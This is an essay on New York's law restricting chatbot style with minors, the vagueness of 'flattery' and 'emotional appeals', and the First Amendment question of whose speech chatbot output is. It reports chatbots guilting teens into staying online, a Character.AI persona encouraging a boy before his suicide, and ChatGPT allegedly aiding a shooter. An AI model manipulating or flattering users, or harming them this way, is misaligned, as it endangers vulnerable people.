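| "I'm sorry you had a bad day" | Forbidden: uses "I", and arguably suggests emotion | Arguably forbidden: suggests emotion |
| "I think your second draft is stronger" | Forbidden: uses "I", and gives a personal opinion | Forbidden: gives a personal opinion |
| "Great question" | Probably allowed: no "I", and no conflict with the user's safety | Unclear: could be flattery |

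So the amendments clearly rescued only one of the four sentences, and they put "Great question" at risk.

An operator could avoid most of the trouble by rewording the chatbot's replies. "The second draft is stronger because it states the thesis first" gives the student the same advice, arguably better, without presenting it as the chatbot's view. Sympathy is harder to reword. If a teenager complains about her day, the chatbot could reply "That sounds like a bad day," which should count as a direct response and doesn't claim that the chatbot is sorry, but is a little colder.

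### The case for the law and the objections

The sponsors argued mainly by citing the deaths of teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores, who carried the bill, cited Adam Raine's death. According to Brinsa, the sponsor's memo describes chatbots that simulate sadness when young users leave, which makes the users feel guilty and keeps them online.

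Common Sense Media explains in its fact sheet why the law restricts style as well as dangerous advice. It argues that children who start with homework and move on to personal topics tend to take the answers as advice from a trusted friend, so they have more trouble recognizing harm. If a friendly manner creates misplaced trust, it makes sense to regulate that manner. This argument is strong for a chatbot that begs a child not to leave but much weaker for one that says "Great question", and it depends on evidence about how chatbot wording affects young people.

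The Business Council thought the bill would catch useful and harmless speech. Its examples included a tutor that says "I think you did a great job on that answer" and the greeting "How can I help you today?" The tutor's praise could violate both the opinion clause and the flattery clause of the final text, but the greeting is a poor example because it doesn't ask about emotions. The Council also complained in its memo that a chatbot could announce that it was an AI in every conversation and still break the law. That remains true of the final text, which has no defense for operators that disclose and no period in which to fix a violation before paying for it.

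The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, opposed the bill three times. In February, CCIA (2026) warned that companies could not tell in advance whether they complied, and that a ban on encouraging users "to self-isolate" might cover basic public health warnings. That phrase is still in the law, although a court would almost certainly not punish a chatbot for telling a child with measles to stay home.

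In a June letter, CCIA added that the restrictions would "effectively eliminate" personalized tutoring, creative writing and special education tools that use emotional engagement. This probably overstates the effect on tutoring. A tutor can adapt to a student within a session, and a record of the student's trouble with fractions may not count as a personal matter. The claim about creative writing is more persuasive, at least where the chatbot itself plays a human character. The letter also quoted an outdated version of the flattery clause. Legislators had deleted its safety condition in May, which made the clause broader than the one CCIA was attacking. In July, CCIA asked Hochul for a veto and again called the definitions "vague and subjective".

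Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, did not oppose the law but similarly asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Brinsa repeats the forum's example of a chatbot that tells a child "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or flattery, and might also imply an emotion. Tech:NYC, an industry group whose members include Google and Meta, said the law's vague language raises First Amendment concerns.

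### Are "flattery" and "emotional appeals" too vague?

Under the vagueness doctrine, courts can strike down laws that leave people guessing what is forbidden or give officials so little guidance that they can enforce them however they like. The doctrine rests on the constitutional guarantee of due process, so an operator could invoke it even if courts decided that chatbot output was not speech. The operator's challenge would be stronger if the output was speech. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulations and laws with civil penalties, and less in laws that threaten constitutional rights such as free speech. S9051 is a business regulation with civil penalties, but it also restricts what chatbots can say.

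"Flattery" is the most vulnerable term. It usually means excessive or insincere praise. Insincerity is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear whether the model has a real opinion that its praise could misrepresent. To judge excess, somebody would have to read a student's essay and decide whether "Great essay!" was too much. A challenger would cite *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), in which the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against groups that behaved on sidewalks in a manner "annoying" to passersby, reasoning that what annoys some people does not annoy others. People similarly disagree about what praise is excessive, although the Cincinnati ordinance was a criminal law.

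"Sycophancy" is easier to defend. AI developers use the word for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and they can test for it, for example by objecting to correct answers and recording how often the model abandons them. Courts generally accept terms that have a well-known technical meaning in the regulated industry. But the statute pairs "sycophancy" with "flattery", which suggests that legislators may have meant the word in its everyday sense.

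The ban on "emotional appeals" clearly covers statements like "Please don't go, I'll be lonely." It could also cover "Please don't give up" or "Please tell your mom about this," which many parents would want a chatbot to say to a desperate child. If a student asks for an animal shelter fundraising letter, the result will appeal to emotion, but it should be lawful because nobody would take it as the chatbot's own appeal.

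The state's best reply is that these are ordinary English words that officials can define more precisely. The attorney general has a general power to issue rules, and could define flattery as praise meant to build attachment, with a list of safe phrases such as "Great question" and "Well done." Federal courts must consider the limits that a state agency places on a state law. In *Ward v. Rock Against Racism*, the Supreme Court considered New York City's own reading of its bandshell guidelines and added that even rules restricting expression need not be perfectly clear. The state could also point to easy cases. "You're the most special girl I've ever talked to" is flattery on any definition, so an operator whose chatbot says it to a fourteen-year-old would have a weak argument that the word is unclear.

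This reply would be much stronger if the rules existed. Bot Mutiny found none as of October 30, two months before the law takes effect, and the statute does not require the attorney general to write any. The bill's history also makes a narrow definition harder to defend, because legislators removed a limit from its flattery clause. A challenger would say that a rule restoring the limit contradicts their decision. New York's text also lacks the purpose requirement that limits Washington's rule on praise.

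If a court found "flattery" too vague, the law's severability clause would allow the other prohibitions to stand. An operator could still have to keep its chatbot from claiming to have emotions.

### What a violation could cost

The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, the figure in the January text and both amended versions. Common Sense Media's fact sheet instead lists $5,000. The attorney general can also seek court orders, damages, the return of profits, and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

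The statute does not define what counts as a single violation. Suppose an operator's chatbot sends a million messages to minors and 1,000 of them (0.1%) break a rule, mostly with phrases such as "I'm so happy for you." If each of those messages counts as a violation, the maximum penalty is $25 million.

Other readings give very different results. The law makes it unlawful to provide unsafe features "to a covered user", which suggests counting violations by user. If the 1,000 messages went to 200 teenagers, the maximum would be $5 million. If each unsafe feature is one violation, the maximum for a single feature might be $25,000. A court can also impose less than the maximum. Article 47's daily cap avoids some of this uncertainty.

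It is also unclear whether one forbidden message is enough for liability. The statute covers design features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. Fox Rothschild, a law firm, describes New York as the first state to prohibit such features outright, whereas Washington and Oregon require operators to take reasonable measures. An operator could argue that a stray compliment is not a "design feature" because nobody designed it. The attorney general could answer that the operator chose to offer a model that gives compliments. If the attorney general is right, an operator could owe a penalty despite taking every reasonable precaution.

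## Whose speech is a chatbot's output?

New York's attorney general can seek a penalty if a chatbot tells a fifteen-year-old "I'm so happy for you." To rely on the First Amendment, the operator must show that the penalty restricts somebody's speech, but no person composed the sentence. Lawyers and scholars have variously proposed that the right belongs to the company behind the chatbot, the user who prompted it, the user as a listener, or even the AI. Others think the output is nobody's speech. If they are right, a state would normally need only a rational reason for a style rule, a test that governments almost always pass.

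The Supreme Court has not decided whose speech a chatbot's output is. The best-known ruling on the question comes from a federal trial judge in Florida, in a case about a boy's attachment to a chatbot.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III was fourteen when he downloaded Character.AI in April 2023. The app let users chat with fictional people, celebrities and characters that other users had made. He talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, especially Daenerys, and exchanged declarations of love with that chatbot. He quit his school basketball team and spent more time alone, and a therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 he asked the Daenerys chatbot what it would say if he could come home "right now", and it answered "please do my sweet king." He died by suicide shortly afterwards.

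His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had once employed them and later supplied the company with computing services. Her complaint described the app's style in detail, alleging that characters wrote "Uhm" and "Heh", stuttered to convey nervousness, and displayed an ellipsis as if they were typing, and that many insisted they were real people. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida had to take these allegations as true because the defendants had asked for dismissal before any evidence came in.

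Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. In a brief quoted in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025), the company invoked "the rights of listeners to receive speech regardless of its source". It also cited many earlier cases in which courts dismissed suits blaming media and technology companies for a suicide or a killing. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct When Role Playing Chatbots Allegedly Harm Minors*, published by AEI, a free-market think tank, found a "mountain" of precedent for this argument. Garcia's lawyers replied that words are speech only if somebody intends to convey a message, and that language models are "machines without sentience or cognition".

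On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway ruled that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, a preliminary point that matters for later cases. Litigants ordinarily cannot rely on other people's rights. But in *Craig v. Boren* (1976) the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law on behalf of the young men the law barred it from serving, and Conway thought a chatbot company was in a similar position.

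The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech, and it did not. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared Character.AI to video games and social media, both of which the Supreme Court has protected, without explaining how it was similar. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, the Court had protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Daenerys is a character who speaks in dialogue, so a better brief might have supplied much of the missing explanation.

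Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She left the question open, and the company could have raised the defense again once there was evidence about how the model worked.

She also let the product liability claims proceed, but only where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions within it. Her examples of alleged design choices included the missing age checks and the characters' human mannerisms. The second example would help a state defend a style rule, but it is hard to reconcile with her distinction, because a company cannot remove "Uhm" from a character's lines without changing what the character says.

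AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) said that the ruling was mistaken, and FIRE argued that it broke with a tradition of extending the First Amendment to each new medium. The company had no automatic right to appeal at that stage of the case, so it requested permission, and FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) supported the request. The parties settled in January 2026, before any appeals court had considered the question. The trial judge's order does not bind other courts, and it expressly left the main question open.

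### The company as speaker

AI companies would like to claim a chatbot's output as their own expression. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, supports this claim with *Moody v. NetChoice*. The Supreme Court said in that case that a social media company engages in expression when it decides which posts to rank, label or remove, though the passage was not strictly necessary to its decision. Barthold argues that an AI company does the same kind of editing when it selects training data, sets the goals of later training and designs guardrails.

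Barthold's best example is Google's image generator, which in early 2024 produced pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. People blamed Google, and Google changed the system. Barthold argues that nobody would have cared if the pictures had not expressed choices that Google controlled.

Elon Musk's xAI made a broader claim on April 9, 2026, when it sued Colorado over a law requiring developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The company argued that developing a model is itself an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk's xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026) reports xAI's argument that the law would force it to "embed the state's preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems". Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes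 in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* reports that xAI said compliance could mean retraining its chatbot Grok or hard-coding extra guardrails.

If a court accepted this theory in full, almost any style rule would restrict speech, because a developer usually has to retrain or re-instruct a model to change how it talks. Ordinary rules about AI in hiring would restrict speech too, even when the system's only output is a score that no applicant sees. A judge might well protect the way Grok answers questions about politics without treating every engineering decision as expression.

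No judge had ruled on the theory when the case paused. The Justice Department had moved to join xAI's side, and on April 27 a magistrate judge stayed enforcement of the law two months before it was due to take effect, according to National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). The parties had jointly asked for the stay. HR Dive reports that xAI would return to court within 28 days of Colorado adopting rules to implement the law or passing a new one to replace or amend it. In a separate suit against California's law on disclosing training data, xAI failed to get a preliminary injunction and appealed, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

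### Justice Barrett's question

The main difficulty for the companies is a concurring opinion in *Moody* itself. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that a platform expresses itself if its owners decide to exclude posts supporting some position and write an algorithm to find them, because the algorithm only carries out their decision. She was less sure about owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let a large language model decide what is hateful. She asked whether "a human being with First Amendment rights" has made the expressive choice in that case.

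Barrett did not answer the question, and no other justice joined her opinion. Conway still found the opinion instructive and thought Character.AI's output looked more like the second case. Barthold complains that other judges, in disputes over social media feeds, have also treated a question as a conclusion.

For Mia, the companion persona, the answer to Barrett's question depends on the words. If the operator's system prompt tells the model to call every user "sweetheart", a person chose that word and the model only repeats it. If the prompt says "be warm" and the model generates "I'm sorry you had a bad day", a person chose only the mood. The plain "I" in a search assistant's answer may reflect no decision, since the model picked it up in training and perhaps nobody at the company ever discussed it. The developer could reply that it kept the habit when it could have trained it away, but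 failing to remove a habit is weak evidence of a message.

Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy proposed a stricter test in *Speech Certainty* (2025). They argue that words count as speech only if the speaker knows what he said when he said it. Programmers cannot know what a machine-learning system will output, so on this view the output is not their speech. The word "sweetheart" might pass the test, but "I'm sorry you had a bad day" would fail, however carefully the company had worked on Mia's warmth.

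Barthold responds that the law has never demanded so much control. Jackson Pollock did not know where every drop of paint would land. The organizers of the Boston parade in *Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) let almost anyone march and imposed no common theme, yet the Supreme Court protected their event. The analogies are imperfect, because Pollock could look at a canvas before he exhibited it, while nobody reads Mia's reply before the teenager does. The marchers were also people with messages of their own. Barthold's stronger argument is that judges would struggle to decide how much human choice is enough. A persona might be one line or forty pages long, and it would be odd if the length of a system prompt determined the operator's constitutional rights.

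Claiming authorship also creates a legal risk for the operator. An operator that tells a judge it deliberately created Mia's affectionate manner will find it hard to convince New York's attorney general that nobody designed a particular compliment and that it was therefore not a "design feature." Washington's rule on excessive praise depends on what the praise was designed to do, so the same brief could be used there as evidence against the operator.

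### The user as speaker

In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson are inclined to protect chatbot output, partly because people use chatbots to speak. A candidate who asks a chatbot for a stump speech and delivers it is speaking, just as she would be if an aide had written it. Sunstein reasons similarly about liability. He thinks that if someone gets ChatGPT to write a libel about a neighbor and posts it, courts should treat that person like anyone else who passes on another writer's libel.

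In both examples the user adopts the words and addresses them to other people. Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo had a similar situation in mind in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019), which describes bots as an emerging medium for informing, entertaining and criticizing. They warned that enforcing a duty to label bots could reveal the identities of people who speak anonymously through them. That concern fits the automated accounts covered by California's 2018 bot law, but it fits a companion app less well because Mia's words go to the user.

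Treating the user as the speaker is difficult in most style disputes. A teenager who types that he had a bad day is the audience for a chatbot's reply of "I'm sorry", and it would be strange to call him its author. Even users who invent a character on Character.AI may write little of what it says. They supply a name, a description and a definition, but Garcia alleged that the characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data.

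Most style rules also don't restrict the user's own speech. New York's abandoned pronoun clause covered "I" only where the word described the chatbot, so a student could still have asked for a cover letter beginning "I am writing to apply". Fiction is the important exception. If a sixteen-year-old writes Romeo's lines and wants the chatbot to answer as Juliet, she is writing half of a scene. Under a ban on human characters, she could still write her lines, but the chatbot couldn't supply the replies they were written for. Of all the users New York's law affects, she probably has the best claim that it restricts her own expression.

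### The right to listen

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson thought that users' rights, including the right to listen, were likely more important than the rights of a program's creators. Barthold also puts listeners first, because their claim does not depend on finding a human author. He relies on Supreme Court decisions protecting people who wanted to receive information. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Post Office held back a Chinese magazine as communist propaganda unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. The Court struck down the requirement because it limited the addressee's rights. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it held that a man could keep obscene films at home, even though the state could have banned their sale.

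A state might argue that listeners are entitled only to what remains after it regulates the supplier. In reply, Barthold relies on *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller strictly liable for obscenity in his stock because such a seller would offer only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful ones. Similarly, a chatbot operator facing penalties of up to $25,000 per violation may remove much lawful warmth to be sure of removing the flattery.

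Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) object in *Intentionally Unintentional* that a right to receive speech requires speech, and they think a language model's output isn't speech. Cases on Barthold's own list can support their view. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy v. Virginia Citizens Consumer Council* (1976), the Court protected consumers who wanted to know drug prices, but it also wrote that "Freedom of speech presupposes a willing speaker." The Chinese magazine in *Lamont* also had human writers.

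Barthold admits that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the other half of the right to speak. But he points to other passages that value information for its own sake, including one from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) on the importance of bare facts. Neither set of passages settles the matter, because the Court was not considering text without a human author. Even Sunstein, who invokes readers' rights in rejecting viewpoint discrimination, calls it "an unanswered question" whether people have a right to hear something from AI.

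If courts do recognize the right, it would cover both the scripted persona and the stray "I", since a reader's interest in a word does not depend on who chose it. But users would lose more from some restrictions than from others. A user who gets "Here are three options" instead of "I found three options" has lost almost nothing, while a lonely adult who pays for Mia's company loses most of what he wanted if she can no longer say that she missed him. So a listener-based theory may protect affection and role-play more than pronouns. An operator defending "I" would do better to ask why the state needs to ban a word that makes so little difference.

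Most of the new state laws concern speech to children. *Brown* confirmed that minors have substantial First Amendment rights, so their age weakens the argument from listeners' rights but does not defeat it.

### Nobody's speech

Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, two of whom are AI researchers, argue that the First Amendment does not protect a chatbot's output. In their view, a language model is not a speaker because it only predicts likely text and has no intention to communicate. They say that no binding American precedent protects anything created without a human's significant and intentional involvement. They also doubt that protection would serve the usual purposes of free speech, such as self-government and self-expression, and fear that it would stop governments from dealing with misinformation and other harms.

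They anticipate the reply that software is speech. Courts have protected source code, which the Sixth Circuit, in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), called "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas". But programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, while a model consists of numerical weights. The code cases would also be of little use against a style rule, because a ban on flattery, for example, concerns what the chatbot tells a child and would leave programmers free to exchange code.

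Peter Salib reached a similar conclusion in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), but he would still have courts review laws about chatbot output under a less demanding First Amendment test. He argues that nobody communicates through the output, but that laws about it can still affect human speech. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026) draws on the claim, from a 2021 paper comparing language models to parrots, that the models' text "is not grounded in communicative intent".

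Garcia's lawyers had also argued from intent, relying on a test from cases about conduct, such as flag burning, where a court has to decide whether an act conveys a message at all. Conway agreed with the company that the test belongs in those cases. But she still required that the output be "expressive", so it is unclear how much of the argument from intent she rejected.

The best argument against this position is that if a chatbot's answers are not speech, the First Amendment might not stop a state from dictating their politics. An advocate quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gave the example of a rule that chatbots may recognize only two genders. Barthold asks liberals to imagine Donald Trump controlling AI outputs, and conservatives to imagine Google's image generator as a government mandate.

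Existing law may offer some protection against this. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Supreme Court held that government may not take sides even within a category of speech that it could ban completely. Nobody knows whether that principle extends to text that is not speech. Salib's intermediate position avoids much of the problem, since a rule about genders would probably fail even a moderate test.

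The skeptics concede that some of the output covered by style rules may be speech. Atkinson and colleagues limit their argument to general-purpose models, and they accept that a developer who steers a model toward one specific piece of text may be speaking through it. A notice that the operator wrote word for word would qualify as speech. Mia's scripted greeting probably would too, and parts of her backstory might. Filtering out some bad answers would not make the remaining output speech. On this theory, the stray "I" is therefore the easiest thing to regulate, but New York's legislators gave up that restriction when they deleted the pronoun clause. They kept their rules on personas, where a person is more likely to have written some of the text.

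### The machine as speaker

Few people argue that today's chatbots themselves have free-speech rights. Toni Massaro, Helen Norton and Margot Kaminski came closest in *SIRI-OUSLY 2.0* (2017), which considers "strong AI", meaning hypothetical machines that actually think. They observed that free-speech law has come to focus on benefiting listeners and restraining government, and that neither requires a human speaker. They presented this as a finding about the law and did not claim that such machines existed.

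Character Technologies and OpenAI have used some of the same language in court, where both claimed rights for a "nonhuman speaker", according to Columbia Journalism Review. In *Garcia*, Character Technologies quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of "speech, not speakers". The remark comes from *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which protected political spending by corporations. A corporation isn't human either, but unlike a chatbot, it has people who choose its words, and it is a legal person that can sue and pay damages.

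Conway dealt with the idea in a footnote citing *Miles v. City Council of Augusta* (1983), in which the owners of Blackie the Talking Cat objected to buying a business license. The Eleventh Circuit refused to hear a claim about Blackie's freedom of speech because he was not a "person", and added that he could "clearly speak for himself". According to Bomboy, Character Technologies protested that three sentences in a humorous footnote could not decide the case. The objection has some merit, because the Eleventh Circuit decided that the cat had no rights and did not consider whether people had a right to hear him.

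If courts accepted a machine as a speaker, the rules about chatbots claiming to have feelings would be the most suspect. New York's ban on misleading minors about a chatbot's "non-sentient nature" would let the state decide what a speaker may say about its own mind. This argument does not help an operator in a lawsuit today.

### The suits against OpenAI

Two days before Conway's order, a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in a libel suit by Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. Among other grounds, the judge applied the same rule that would protect a newspaper, derived from *New York Times v. Sullivan*, that a public figure must prove knowing or reckless falsehood. The ruling is consistent with the idea that a company can be the speaker, but the court did not need to decide whose speech the answer was.

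Several later suits could raise the question more directly. The parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, and legal experts told the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper, that the case could depend on whether the First Amendment protects ChatGPT. The parents allege that his death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices". That accusation could also help OpenAI, which might answer that deliberate choices about how ChatGPT talks are expression.

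The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

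Some rulings in these cases concern only procedure. In April 2026, a federal judge in California let a suit proceed over the deaths of a man and his mother, whom he killed before killing himself after using ChatGPT. The judge was deciding whether to wait for related cases in state court (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). On October 14, 2026, eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

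Even a clear ruling in one of the cases over a death might not settle much about style. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide or helped a killer. A court could reject a free-speech defense without deciding whose speech the output was, because the law does not protect people who knowingly assist a crime. A court judging a ban on flattery would have much more trouble avoiding that issue, because "Great question!" would be lawful if any human said it.

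## When may the government forbid a word, a pronoun or a tone?

If courts decide that a chatbot's output is somebody's speech, its operator can invoke a line of cases that protect how people speak as well as what they say. The U.S. Supreme Court restated the principle in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), which describes every individual's right to decide "how best to speak". These cases all involve human speakers, not products that call themselves "I", but lawyers will still argue from them because they are the closest precedents available.

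### Rude words and foreign languages

In 1968 Paul Cohen wore a jacket that read "Fuck the Draft" in a Los Angeles courthouse, and a court sentenced him to thirty days in jail for disturbing the peace. He would not have been arrested for a jacket that read "End the Draft". In *Cohen v. California* (1971), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction by five votes to four. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a state may not clean up public debate to the point where it is "grammatically palatable to the most squeamish among us". People often choose words "as much for their emotive as their cognitive force", he explained, so a state that forbids the strong word removes part of the message. He also warned that governments risk suppressing ideas when they ban particular words, as Teaching American History's *Cohen v. California* notes.

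*Cohen* concerned a profanity on a jacket, but its point that words carry emotive force as well as information also applies to a chatbot that says "I'm sorry you had a bad day." "That sounds like a bad day" conveys the same information with less sympathy. Under *Cohen*, a state cannot defend a ban on sympathetic words merely by showing that the chatbot can still convey the same information.

California had also argued that it was protecting unwilling viewers, including women and children. Harlan answered that they could avert their eyes, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Cohen v. California*. The U.S. Supreme Court recognized a much stronger interest in avoiding unwanted speech at home. That exception gives states limited help in regulating companion apps, because a teenager who talks to one in her bedroom chose to open it.

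The Court later protected offensive names in business. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the trademark office had refused to register the name of the Slants, an Asian American rock band trying to reclaim a slur, because federal law barred marks that disparage people. In *Iancu v. Brunetti* (2019), the office had refused to register the clothing brand FUCT under a bar on "immoral or scandalous" marks. Both owners could still use their names and lost only the benefits of registration, but the Court struck down both provisions as viewpoint discrimination. The first allowed marks that praised people but not marks that insulted them, and the second favored marks that fit society's moral standards over marks that defied them.

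Three justices in *Brunetti* would have upheld the ban on scandalous trademarks by reading it to cover only vulgar modes of expression, regardless of the opinion expressed. The majority replied that Congress had not written that law, but it did not decide whether such a law would be valid. A state can therefore still argue that a rule confined to the manner of speaking is viewpoint-neutral.

Courts have also considered whether a choice of language is part of the speech. In 1988 Arizona voters amended the state constitution to require the government and its employees to act only in English. Maria-Kelly Yniguez, who handled malpractice claims for the state, stopped speaking Spanish to claimants who knew no English. The amendment's sponsors argued that choosing a language is conduct, separate from the message. In *Yniguez v. Arizonans for Official English* (1995), the federal appeals court for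 the western states rejected that argument and struck down the amendment by six votes to five. The Supreme Court vacated the decision in 1997 because Yniguez had left her job years earlier and no longer had a live dispute, so the ruling is not a precedent.

The Arizona Supreme Court struck down the same amendment in *Ruiz v. Hull* (1998), partly under the First Amendment. The court stressed that the amendment cut off people with little English from their government and kept officials from communicating with them. In *Asian American Business Group v. City of Pomona* (1989), a federal trial judge struck down a California city's rule that businesses with signs in foreign characters had to devote half the space to English letters. The judge regarded the choice of language as an expression of culture and therefore as content. The city said it wanted emergency crews to be able to identify buildings,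 but a legible street number would serve that purpose.

The language cases help a chatbot operator less than they seem to. A claimant who speaks only Spanish may learn nothing from an answer in English, but a user gets the same information from "Here are three options" as from "I found three options." A shopkeeper's language is also part of his identity, and it would be hard to say the same of a pronoun that a model learned in training.

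### Pronouns for other people

The rules at issue in recent cases about pronouns and gender identity are more like a chatbot rule, but courts have reached different results. In *Meriwether v. Hartop* (2021), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Ohio and three other states, let a philosophy professor sue a public university that had disciplined him for refusing to call a transgender student "she". He had offered to use the student's last name. The university would have let him drop pronouns for everyone, but the court thought he could not teach a discussion class that way without using one by mistake.

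The Sixth Circuit extended this protection to schoolchildren, by ten votes to seven, in *Defending Education v. Olentangy Local School District Board of Education* (2025). A lawyer for an Ohio school district had told a parent that purposefully using pronouns contrary to a classmate's gender identity would violate the district's anti-harassment policy. An organization sued on behalf of parents who believe sex cannot change. Under the policy, a student could call a classmate "he" if the classmate was born female and identified as male, but not if born male and identified as female. The majority reasoned that the two uses differed only in their message about gender, so the policy discriminated by viewpoint. It thought the opposite rule, requiring pronouns that match birth sex, would also discriminate by viewpoint.

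The district replied that students could express their belief in other ways, such as on a T-shirt. The majority rejected this argument because Brunetti, too, could have expressed himself without a registered trademark, and he still won. But the majority did not hold that viewpoint discrimination in schools is always unconstitutional. It ordered a preliminary injunction because the district had produced no evidence that the pronouns would disrupt classes or amount to harassment.

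Judge Jane Stranch, writing for the seven dissenters, saw the policy as limiting one disruptive form of expression. She quoted an earlier judge's line that a high school student may wear "Tinker's armband, but not Cohen's jacket". The armband comes from *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969), in which the Supreme Court protected a silent protest against the Vietnam War.

The judges also disagreed about how hard it is to avoid pronouns. The majority thought it was nearly impossible in ordinary conversation, especially for young students. Stranch pointed out that her 29-page dissent used no gendered third-person pronouns outside quotations. A software company could probably train a chatbot to avoid "I" more reliably than a young student could avoid gendered pronouns.

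On November 6, 2025, the California Supreme Court upheld a pronoun rule for staff at nursing homes and similar facilities in *Taking Offense v. State of California* (Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero, 2025). The rule forbids staff to "willfully and repeatedly" fail to use a resident's chosen name or pronouns after someone has clearly told them which to use, if they do so because of the resident's gender identity or another protected trait. A state appeals court had struck the rule down under strict scrutiny.

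Guerrero treated the provision as a rule about discriminatory conduct. An employer must take down a sign reading "White Applicants Only" because the law forbids discrimination in hiring, and nobody analyzes that law as a restriction on signs. She compared deliberate misgendering to workplace harassment, which can also consist entirely of words. The residents were a captive audience who depended on the staff for intimate care in what was effectively their home. Staff could still express their views about gender in any other lawful way. She added that the provision would easily pass intermediate scrutiny if that test applied. According to CalMatters, two justices joined a separate opinion and nobody dissented.

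The outcomes differed in large part because the Ohio policy could reach students who meant no harm, while California's law covers deliberate, repeated acts by caregivers toward people who cannot get away. But the courts also disagreed on a point that matters for chatbots. Guerrero counted the availability of other words in the law's favor, while the Sixth Circuit majority thought it did not cure viewpoint discrimination.

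*Chiles* has since made it riskier to defend a speech rule as a rule about conduct. Colorado barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, and Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, challenged the ban. Colorado said it was regulating professional conduct, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument by a vote of eight to one. *The First Amendment in Therapy*, an article in the Syracuse Law Review, explains that the Court found viewpoint discrimination because counselors could affirm a client's identity but not help to change it. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the Court, the justices sent the case back for strict scrutiny and strongly hinted that the ban would fail. A companion chatbot resembles Chiles in one respect, because it also only talks with the people who use it.

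### How a chatbot's "I" differs

The arguments on both sides of the human pronoun cases are weaker when applied to a rule against a product calling itself "I", because those cases are about how one person refers to another.

The operator can't make the Ohio parents' argument from conscience. They said that their children had to choose between their beliefs and punishment, but no programmer betrays a conviction when a search assistant says "Here are three options". The operator also has more trouble showing that the wording conveys a message. Anyone who follows American politics can tell what a student means by insisting on "he" for a transgender girl, but few people who read "I found three options" take it as a claim that machines have selves.

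A state that bans chatbots from saying "I" could not defend the ban as a protection against harassment. California's law protected people from words aimed at them, as when a caregiver refuses to use the pronoun a nursing home resident has asked for. A chatbot that says "I" insults nobody, and a user who dislikes it can close the app, so the state would have to find some other harm to justify the ban.

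### Testing a ban on "I"

Suppose that a state forbids chatbots to call themselves "I", "me" or "my", with any user and on any subject, and that a court has accepted that the output is speech. This ban would be broader than the clause that New York's legislators dropped, which protected only minors.

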